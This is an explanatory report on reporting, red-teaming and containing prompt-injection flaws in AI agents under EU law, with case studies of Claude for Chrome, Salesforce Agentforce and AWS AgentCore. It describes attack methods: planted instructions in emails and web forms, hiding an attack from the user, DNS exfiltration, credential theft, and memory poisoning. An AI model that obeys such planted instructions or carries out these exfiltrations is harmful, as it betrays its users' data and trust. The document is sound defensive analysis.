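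Easier reporting will probably bring more bad reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said in an interview for *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that such schemes have to manage large numbers of reports, many of them not serious, and need credible organisations behind them. Security researchers consulted by the FLARE-AI team expected many nearly identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that compares the reports' meaning.

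Sending one report to many recipients multiplies the time wasted if the report is wrong. If an analyst needs half an hour to reject a mistaken report, sending it to twelve companies wastes six hours of their time and perhaps two minutes of the sender's. Vendors might start discarding everything from FLARE-AI, as software maintainers already do with many AI-written reports. Having CERT/CC or a clearinghouse check each report before passing it on would prevent much of this waste, but it would add a delay, and somebody would have to pay for the staff.

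Both proposals apply only once someone has found a flaw and wants to report it. Bounties might attract more searchers, but searchers would choose their own targets, and many would pick well-known products. An assistant that nobody had tested would have no reported flaws in the clearinghouse's statistics, and a customer could easily mistake it for a safe one.

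## Reporting duties under European Union law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is mandatory for vendors, whereas taking part in FLARE-AI or a clearinghouse is voluntary. It applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU, even if the vendor is based elsewhere. Since 11 September 2026, vendors have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties, including having a coordinated disclosure policy, begin on 11 December 2027.

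Ireland's national cybersecurity authority confirms on the NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page that the reporting duty has begun. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary match those in the 2024 text. The Commission published guidance on the law in July 2026, but it is not binding and changed no duties or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). (The site is an independent guide, not an official one.)

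### Vulnerabilities, exploited vulnerabilities and incidents

A vendor's duty to report depends on which of these legal terms applies:

| Term | Meaning in the Cyber Resilience Act | Must the vendor report it to authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit | No, but it may |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | A vulnerability that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission | Yes |
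| Severe incident | An event that harms or could harm the product's protection of important data or functions, or that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems | Yes |

The word "susceptibility" probably covers prompt injection. An assistant that obeys strangers' emails has a weakness that attackers can exploit, even if its vendor calls this an architectural limitation, as GitHub did. It is less clear what counts as a single vulnerability. If attackers succeed against one agent with ten different wordings, the vendor might have to file one report or ten.

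A researcher's test does not count as exploitation, because the law's preamble exempts vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. The reports from Aim, Guan and Khan would therefore not have triggered the 24-hour duty.

### Who receives a report, and when

The vendor files its report on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the vendor makes most of its security decisions. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that this CSIRT then passes the report to the CSIRTs in other EU countries where the product is available.

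The early warning, due within 24 hours, can be very short. Within 72 hours of learning of the attack, the vendor must describe the general nature of the problem, the steps it has taken and the steps users can take. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, so there is no deadline if the vendor produces neither. The CSIRT can ask for progress reports in the meantime.

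The vendor must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. The law sets no fixed deadline for this. If the vendor takes too long, the CSIRT may inform users itself.

The 24 hours begin when the vendor becomes aware of the attack. Under the Commission's guidance, a vendor is aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that the attack happened, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says that the first sign may be a customer's complaint or a news story, and that the duty to report continues after the vendor stops supporting the product. ENISA's platform does not yet record when a vendor became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. An authority that suspected a late report would therefore depend heavily on the vendor's own records.

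Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the article on fines is not among the provisions that apply early, so the law, read literally, does not let authorities fine a vendor for a late report until December 2027. Even then, small companies will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Which AI agents the law covers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software, along with any remote processing they need. Whether it covers software depends mainly on where the software runs, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

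| How people get the agent | Does the law cover it? |
|---|---|
| They install it, as a program, phone app or browser extension | Yes |
| They install a program that needs the vendor's servers to work | Yes, including the servers' part in running it |
| They use it only through a web browser | Generally not |
| They install an open-source agent that its maker earns money from | Yes |
| They install an open-source agent that nobody earns money from | No |

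Claude Code and Cursor are installed programs, so the law covers them. It probably also covers an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers but appears inside an installed email program, because the assistant could not work without those servers.

The law covers server software only if the vendor developed it or was responsible for its development. If a small company builds an agent on another company's hosted model, the model service may therefore fall outside the law. The small company would have to report attacks on its agent, even though the model maker might know more about them.

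An assistant that people use only in a browser is generally exempt, even though an attacker could use a malicious email to steal the same data from it. The exemption matters less if the vendor also offers an installed app that uses the same servers, because a flaw in the servers is then also a flaw in the app. Larger cloud providers have separate security duties under another EU law, the NIS2 directive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the Commission's guidance could leave some of them having to meet similar requirements under both laws.

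The agents that Guan attacked on GitHub are harder to classify. Developers add Anthropic's and Google's components to their own projects, but the components usually run on GitHub's machines. The test in the guidance is whether the software runs on a system that is, in Addleshaw Goddard's words, "on the user's side", and a rented machine could arguably count.

A company that gives software away but uses it to sell other services is not exempt. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. Stewards, which are foundations and other organisations that support commercially used open-source projects, have lighter duties and face no fines. ENISA's factsheet lists stewards among those who must report, but its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page adds "once applicable". The article on stewards is not among those that apply early, so their duty to report appears to begin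 in December 2027.

### The duties that begin in December 2027

From 11 December 2027, vendors of covered products must have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy. They must also publish a contact address for vulnerability reports and give users a way to reach them other than a chatbot. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues surveyed had no reporting channel, and any of those vendors that sell covered products in the EU will need one.

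Vendors must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" in relation to the risk. The law sets no specific number of days, so a finder's 90-day deadline may still put more pressure on a slow vendor than the law does.

When a security update is available, the vendor must publish a description of the vulnerability, its severity, the affected product and what users should do. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too dangerous. If the law covers the coding agents that Guan tested, Anthropic and Google could not again fix a flaw without disclosing it. But this duty applies only to fixed vulnerabilities, and many prompt injections have no complete fix.

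A different requirement may be more useful for those. A product's instructions must mention foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant security risks. For a coding agent, that could mean warning users not to give it secrets while it reads text written by strangers.

Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. This requirement depends on the vendor's own assessment of the risks, so authorities will probably accept an email agent if its vendor can show that it has limited the damage planted instructions can do. A strict reading might ban almost every email agent, because nobody can reliably stop a model from obeying such instructions.

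A vendor that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maker and share any fix it has written. Some reports that now stop at the company selling the agent might therefore reach the model's maker. Outside researchers gain less, since the law only encourages governments to protect them from prosecution and lawsuits.

The reporting duty applies to products already on the market, but these products are exempt from the other new requirements until the vendor substantially modifies them. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or increases the risk in a way the vendor did not originally foresee. The preamble's example is adding a new way to enter data into an application. Connecting an agent to a new source of text written by strangers could well qualify, so many agents may not stay exempt for long.

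### An email flaw with no known attack

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw like EchoLeak in an installed email program's assistant. The vendor takes 150 days to fix it, and nobody finds evidence of an attack. The vendor does not have to tell the authorities or its users anything during that time. If this happens after December 2027, the vendor must publish the details once it has released a security update. The researcher could voluntarily inform a CSIRT or ENISA, much as FLARE-AI lets finders send reports to CERT/CC, but a CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first.

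Suppose on day 60 the vendor finds in its logs that a stranger has used the flaw to steal mail. The vendor must send an early warning by day 61 and a fuller notification by day 63. It must also inform affected users, although the fix is still three months away. The final report is due by day 164.

The flaw is equally dangerous in both versions, but the vendor found the attack only in the second. The reporting duty does not require a vendor to search its logs whenever a researcher reports a flaw, so a vendor that doesn't look might never have anything to report. From December 2027, covered products must record relevant activity, such as access to data, unless the user opts out. This should at least leave more evidence for vendors that do look.

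### A stolen publishing credential

Suppose instead that an attacker uses a flaw in a company's release process to steal a credential for publishing its coding agent, as happened at Cline. This is a severe incident rather than an exploited vulnerability, because the flaw is in the company's systems, not in the product.

If the company confirms the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday, its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, its notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and its final report a month after the notification. The company must report even if the attacker has published nothing, because an incident is severe if it is capable of introducing malicious code. It must also inform affected users, who could then turn off automatic updates before an altered version appears.

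The reporting duties might not have helped Cline's users. Cline received a warning a week before the altered release but wrongly believed it had already revoked the credential, so it could have argued that it was not reasonably certain of an incident. Khan's original report would not have triggered the reporting deadline either, because he had not reported an attack. The duty to enforce a disclosure policy also may not cover a report like his, because the law's rules on handling vulnerabilities concern flaws in products and his report was about a workflow.

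### The risk of telling more people

Compulsory reporting creates a registry of flaws that vendors may not have fixed. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) calls this registry useful for defence but an "extraordinary target" for attackers.

The number of recipients is a concern. A report on a product sold throughout the EU could reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 43%. The 2% figure is invented, and teams that handle such information every day may be much more careful.

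A leak would also reveal less than a researcher's full report, because the 72-hour notification only has to describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack. By the time a vendor reports an exploited vulnerability, at least one attacker already knows about it, so it is no longer fully secret. The objection would be much stronger if vendors also had to report vulnerabilities that nobody was known to have exploited.

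The CSIRT that first receives a report can delay passing it on if there is a good security reason, such as an ongoing coordinated disclosure or a fix that is nearly ready. A 2026 regulation sets out the conditions. In especially sensitive cases, ENISA initially receives only general information. These delays reduce the risk of a leak, but they leave other countries' teams unaware of an attack that may be spreading.

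It is too early to judge how well this works. The platform opened on time (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), but there seem to be no public figures on how many reports it has received or how many arrived late. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA found in its work with smaller companies in the summer of 2026 that more of them knew about the law than could comply with it. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are both due by September 2028.

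### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for harm rather than security flaws. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025.

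The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in some products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Incident reporting should begin on the same dates, because the duty depends on which systems count as high-risk.

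An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk just because it can read private mail. If an attacker used one to steal mail, the maker of the underlying model might still have to report the theft as a breach of fundamental rights, which include data protection. A flaw that had harmed nobody would not be a serious incident under either duty.

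## Looking for flaws on purpose and limiting the damage

Vendors can protect users from flaws that only an attacker knows about by searching for flaws on purpose, limiting what an agent can do, and looking for signs of attack while it runs. The EU's 24-hour deadline and coordinated disclosure don't protect users from these flaws, because the deadline starts when a vendor learns of an attack and coordinated disclosure starts when a well-meaning person finds a flaw.

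These measures make up for different weaknesses in disclosure. Deliberate search makes it more likely that a well-meaning person finds a flaw first, and searching before release can find flaws before attackers have a chance to look for them. Limits on damage help even when an attacker finds a flaw first, because they work whether or not anyone knows about it. Detection can show that someone has already used a flaw, which Microsoft's customers could not determine for themselves after EchoLeak.

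### Competitions to break agents

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public red-teaming competition for AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was the largest such competition at the time, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

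Participants attacked anonymous agents that had rules to follow and simulated tools to use. In one scenario, they had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. They could message the agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read. The organisers added new scenarios each week. An AI system judged the results, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals.

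Every model broke its rules repeatedly. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for instructions that participants typed to the agent. This difference is bad for users because a stranger who wants to hijack someone else's agent usually has to plant instructions.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one try per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models. Attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to work on others too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. A vendor that receives a report about its agent therefore has some reason to think its competitors' users are also at risk.

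Gray Swan's next competition covered only planted instructions and also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looked ordinary to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

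| | 2025 competition | Successor, results published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The lower rates in the second competition do not prove that agents became safer, because the first competition measured success by session and the second by attempt, and attackers in the second also had to hide what they had done. But unlike real attackers, they could read the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type, not as an estimate of how often real ones succeed.

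Most of these models are now out of date, but Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which makes Beam, is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty with other AI companies, in which people attack agents in the form that vendors deploy them. This fills a gap in the earlier competitions, which used simulated assistants. Nobody could have found EchoLeak in a simulated assistant, because it depended on the particular list of websites that Microsoft had approved.

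### Why a fixed set of tests makes an agent look safer

A vendor that tests its agent against a fixed list of attacks learns only how the agent handles those attacks. Suppose 10,000 wordings would work against an assistant, and the vendor has 100 of them on its list. It trains the model until all 100 fail, and the training also blocks half of the others. The test now shows an attack success rate of zero, but 4,950 wordings still work, and an attacker who adapts will keep trying until they find one.

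Dziemian and colleagues warn that security tests become outdated quickly for this reason. They cite research in which adaptive attackers easily got past defences that had scored a perfect 0% on earlier tests. Their solution is to repeat the competition with new scenarios and current models.

A low success rate is also less reassuring if the attacker is persistent. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, 30 attempts give a 93% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in step with attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. An attacker can also practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked, rather than 200 suspicious emails.

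In early tests, Anthropic tried 123 attacks on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act inside the user's browser. When Claude acted without asking for approval, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded, and new protections cut that to 11.2%. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, called the lower one "still a catastrophic failure rate". The true rate may have been higher if Anthropic adjusted its protections using the same 123 attacks, because the protections would then have worked less well against new ones.

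A year later, researchers at the Black Hat conference presented PleaseFix, a class of attacks on five AI browsers and browser extensions. A single request to summarise an inbox could make Claude for Chrome leak the user's Gmail and share their Google Drive, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

### One weakness in ten of eleven agents

A person who finds a flaw in one agent often tells only that agent's vendor. A tester who looks for the same flaw in many products can tell every affected vendor. The security firm Adversa AI tested 11 open-source agents this way and found that ten had the same weakness, which it named GuardFall.

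Agents that run commands on a user's computer usually have a filter that compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns. But the command interpreter rewrites a command before running it, so the computer executes a different text from the one the filter approved. Programmers have known about this kind of trick for about thirty years, according to Adversa AI's *GuardFall*. Paganini (2026) reports in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* that the affected agents included Cline, Goose and OpenHands, and that only Continue resisted.

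We learn more from this result about how developers build agents than we would have from ten separate bug reports. Ten teams apparently trusted the same faulty method, so another team might well do the same. Adversa AI also points out that developers skip human checks because the filter makes them feel safe, so a faulty filter is worse than an obvious lack of one. But the test covered only one weakness, so Continue's passing it is not evidence that Continue is safe in other respects.

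Vendors can search their own products for flaws on a larger scale by automating the attacker. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, rewarding the model when it succeeds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the aim is to find and fix attacks before anyone uses them against real people.

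In one demonstration, the automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* adds that some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, which a human tester would need a lot of patience to work out. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent after the programme found a new class of attack, according to TechInformed.

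These attacks needed no finder, report or embargo. The programme also adapts to each new version of the agent, unlike a fixed test set. However, it can find only what OpenAI chooses to reward in training. It might never find an attack that sends data out through a forgotten approved website if the simulated browser does not include that website. OpenAI expects the search to continue, saying in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

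### Limiting what an email assistant can do

Even if vendors cannot find every flaw, they can reduce what an attacker gains from one. This applies to the earlier example of an assistant that can read a user's whole inbox and send mail.

The simplest way to limit the damage is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools, data and credentials its task requires. An assistant that summarises the day's mail needs to read only today's messages. If 60 messages arrived today and the inbox holds 20,000, an attacker who plants an instruction can reach only 0.3% of the inbox through the assistant. If the assistant also cannot send mail, and shows its summary as plain text without links or images, the attacker has no obvious way to get those 60 messages out.

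The vendor can keep more features by separating strangers' text from powerful tools. One model reads the emails but has no tools and can only fill in a form with fields such as the sender, the date and a proposed meeting time. A second model has the tools and sees the user's request and the completed form, but never the emails. An email with an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger reaches only the first model, which cannot forward anything. The form's fields must be narrow, because the first model could copy the stranger's instruction into a free-text box.

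The third option is to let the assistant take any action but require the user's approval for risky ones. Approving every message soon becomes tiresome, so the vendor might require approval only for messages to people the user has never written to. If the user sends 40 messages a day and four go to new people, the assistant would interrupt four times instead of 40. This rule would not have stopped the resignation email in OpenAI's demonstration, though, because the user had presumably written to the chief executive before.

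| Limit | What a stranger's email could still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Send any message in the inbox to anyone | Nothing |
| Least privilege | Distort today's summary | Replies, and answers about older mail |
| Separation | Put false details in the form, such as the wrong meeting time | Requests such as "do what Anna asks in her email" |
| Approval of every message | Anything the user approves without reading | 40 interruptions a day |
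| Approval for new recipients only | Send a harmful message to someone the user knows | Four interruptions a day |

Many people buy an assistant because it does what Anna asks. A vendor that blocks such requests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and customers can't see the advantage of the safer product until somebody attacks the other. A vendor can reduce this problem by setting limits for each task, with read-only access for summaries and required approval for replies. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses a scale with four levels, from agents that can only read to agents that start and finish work by themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how each level needs its own security controls.

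Approval is the weakest of the three because it depends on a person paying attention. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argues that people who supervise agents soon stop doing so, and Google, Microsoft and IBM agree, according to The Next Web. All four companies sell AI agents or the means to run them, so they benefit if customers accept less supervision, but the concern is reasonable.

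### What logs can show, and to whom

Detection matters most when an attacker has found a flaw and got past the limits. With a complete log of the text the agent read, the tools it used and the addresses it contacted, an investigator could trace a theft from the stolen message back to the email that caused it. A vendor could also set an alarm for actions that do not fit the user's request, such as sending a message when the user asked for a summary. Such a mismatch is a sign that something is wrong, however cleverly the attacker worded the instruction.

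Looking for suspicious text is less practical because attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found one attack in about 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless item in 10,000 would raise about 330 false alarms for every real attack. The people checking the alarms would face the same problem as the user who approves every message.

Who holds the records depends on where the agent runs. The vendor of a hosted assistant has almost all of them, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, and customers have to rely on what it tells them. If a coding agent runs on a developer's computer, the developer may have a record of the commands, but an attacker who can run commands there may be able to delete it. The company that provides the model might have a copy of the conversation but no record of what then happened on the computer.

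Dziemian and colleagues observe that logs of an agent's actions are usually too long and complex for people to check effectively. AI companies also typically do not show users the model's full reasoning, which might reveal an attack.

When an attacker practises on their own account with a hosted agent, the failed attempts are left on the vendor's servers, and vendors could make more use of these records. A vendor that notices someone testing 200 versions of a suspicious email could investigate before any victim receives one. But an honest researcher's tests look the same, so the vendor would need to check before suspending the account.

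An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. A monitoring service quickly flagged Cline's altered release, but people could still download it for hours.

### Claude for Chrome: a flaw the vendor already knew about

From July to October 2026, security firms published findings about three well-known agent products, and each finding tests these safeguards in a different way.

The first concerned Claude for Chrome. Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could start one of nine built-in tasks by faking a click on Claude's website. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The attack required the user to have already installed a malicious extension with permission to run code on Claude's website.

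Tests of the model would have missed this flaw. It worked with three different Claude models because the extension's code never checked whether a person had made the click (The Hacker News, 2026). An ordinary code review could have found the missing check.

The approval step protected users by default, because they had to click a box before Claude read anything. Users who had turned on "Act without asking" didn't have this protection, and Manifold raised its severity score for them from 7.7 to 9.6. Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could switch off approval. Only the extension could create that address at the time, but a later mistake elsewhere might have let an attacker do so.

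The attack would probably have gone undetected. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, Manifold's researchers noted that the user's browser activity and network connections can look normal during such an attack.

Anthropic already knew of the weakness because another firm, LayerX, had reported a broader version of it, ClaudeBleed, in April. Anthropic responded by limiting other extensions to the nine tasks, but it did not restrict which extensions could request them, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*. When Manifold reported the fake clicks on 21 May, Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. Manifold said one extra line of code would have rejected the clicks. Eight releases later, on 7 July, the relevant code was unchanged, and there was still no patch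 on 14 July. The Hacker News found no CVE or advisory.

Searching for flaws does little good if the vendor doesn't act on what it already knows. The limit of nine tasks did help, because it stopped the attacker from giving Claude arbitrary instructions. But if users had turned off approval, the attacker could still use those tasks to have Claude read their mail.

### Salesforce Agentforce: the same form a year later

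Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents that work with their customer records. On 24 September 2026 the security firm Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce. The attacker hid instructions in a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an agent later processed the enquiry, it looked up confidential information such as deal sizes and sent it out. Nobody at the company had to click on anything, as Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

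Salesforce already knew the form was dangerous because Noma Security had reported ForcedLeak, an attack through the same kind of form, in July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce then stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to its statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. SalesBleed got around this kind of control through DNS, the system computers use to find a website's numerical address. A DNS lookup can carry data in the website name, even if the computer never visits the site.

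Attackers have long used DNS to smuggle data out, so a tester trying to defeat the 2025 fix would have had a good chance of finding this flaw. If the tester had only repeated Noma's attack, they would have seen it fail and concluded that the product was safe.

Least privilege would have reduced the damage even if nobody had thought of DNS. An agent that sorts enquiries has to read them, but the agent in Zenity's test also had a tool that could look up accounts, contacts and more. Without that tool, the agent could not have checked whether an enquiry came from an existing customer, which is useful for a sales team to know. Salesforce could have kept most of that benefit by replacing the tool with one that returns only yes or no.

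Requiring human approval would have been less useful, because the agent was doing routine work without supervision and few approval systems would require a person to review a DNS lookup. Someone checking a log of lookups for long and unfamiliar names might have noticed the theft.

Coordinated disclosure worked fairly well in this case. Zenity reported the flaw in June and Salesforce finished its fix on 18 August, within the usual 90 days. But the outcome depended on Zenity choosing to look at Agentforce and finding the flaw before an attacker did.

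### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: permissions that covered every agent

Companies use Amazon Bedrock AgentCore to run agents they have built. In an ordinary chat, Zenity's researchers asked one of these agents to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to a server the researchers controlled. They could then use the credentials from their own computer. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AgentCorruption* that the default permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, not only the one the researchers had talked to.

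The researchers could therefore read other users' private conversations, download other agents' source code and take keys for connected services. They could also plant instructions in other agents' long-term memory. These instructions remain after the stolen credentials expire a few hours later, so a company that only replaced its credentials would have continued to run hijacked agents.

Least privilege would have contained this attack better than any other safeguard. If each agent's permissions had been limited to its own data, the researchers would have taken over only one agent. Comparing the list of permissions with the agent's job would have revealed the problem, even to someone who didn't understand prompt injection. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also warned about the permissions that AgentCore's setup tool created automatically.

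Zenity tested the permissions both before and after AWS narrowed them, so this is also a rare measurement of what a limit achieves in a real product:

| With one agent's credentials, could an attacker... | 22 June 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call other agents? | Yes | No |
| Read private conversations? | Yes | No |
| Take keys from AWS's password store? | Yes | No |

The improvement did not depend on the model refusing anything, because an agent that still gave up its credentials on the second date would have exposed much less. Zenity did not measure how much the change inconvenienced customers. Some may have relied on the broad permissions to let their agents work together, and would now have to grant that access themselves.

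AWS called the behaviour "expected and documented" and did not consider it a vulnerability. Zenity had reported the permissions on 12 January, so AWS took between 161 and 260 days to narrow them. The vendor's view of what counts as a flaw probably affected how quickly it acted, as with GitHub's "architectural limitation".

AWS also has a method that could catch such problems before release. Its Greenlight programme uses automated reasoning to check agents' access controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026). Automated reasoning uses logic to work out everything a set of rules allows, including cases that no tester would think to try. But someone still has to decide what the rules should forbid. If AWS regards access to other agents as expected behaviour, the check would not flag it.

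Another firm, BeyondTrust, found two flaws in AgentCore's software toolkit that let an attacker run commands through the name of a software package. The toolkit rejected names with certain characters, but its list of banned characters was incomplete. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust got past that too (Mascellino, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*). The second fix is in version 1.18.1.

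Here the limits mostly held. The attacker's commands stayed inside an isolated environment and could reach AWS credentials only if the customer had attached some. Customers who attached none, because their agent's code did not need them, would have had none exposed under either faulty version. Logs would have been a less reliable safeguard because, as BeyondTrust noted, an attacker's use of the credentials could look like the application's normal activity.

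### What outsiders find that tests miss

Outsiders published all of these findings, even though vendors knew their own products better than anyone. The period was not unusual. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. A vendor's testers may share assumptions with the product's builders that an outsider has no reason to hold, such as that every click on Claude's website comes from a person.

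Official testers also work under tight limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks to examine a new model. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model and quickly use up their allowance. They also rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. These complaints come from people who test the capabilities of the most advanced models. Testers of agent products may have an easier time, because they can install Claude for Chrome or open an AWS account without special access and take as long as the work requires.

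Reports from outsiders can also change a product's design. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that in April 2026 Capsule Security published flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers steal data through public forms. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat article, reports that Salesforce then made its agents ask for confirmation by default before taking actions by email. Every customer got that protection, including against attacks that Capsule had not tried. The same article says that Microsoft's January patch for Copilot Studio had not fully stopped data from leaving.

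However, the public record makes vendors' own tests look worse than they are, because the flaws vendors find and fix before release usually go unreported, while those found by outsiders are publicized. OpenAI's announcement about Atlas is one of the few in which a vendor described an attack that its own search had found. Nobody can say what share of flaws vendors miss without figures for how many they find internally.

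The two kinds of search also work well together. BeyondTrust retested AWS's first fix and got past it, and LayerX retested Anthropic's first response to ClaudeBleed and found it incomplete. CISA and its partners already advise vendors to let the finder check a fix. Vendors could go further and pay the finder to spend a week trying to defeat it before release. A week's delay would matter little compared with the months that some of these repairs took, and the vendor of a hosted product could put a temporary limit in place on the first day.
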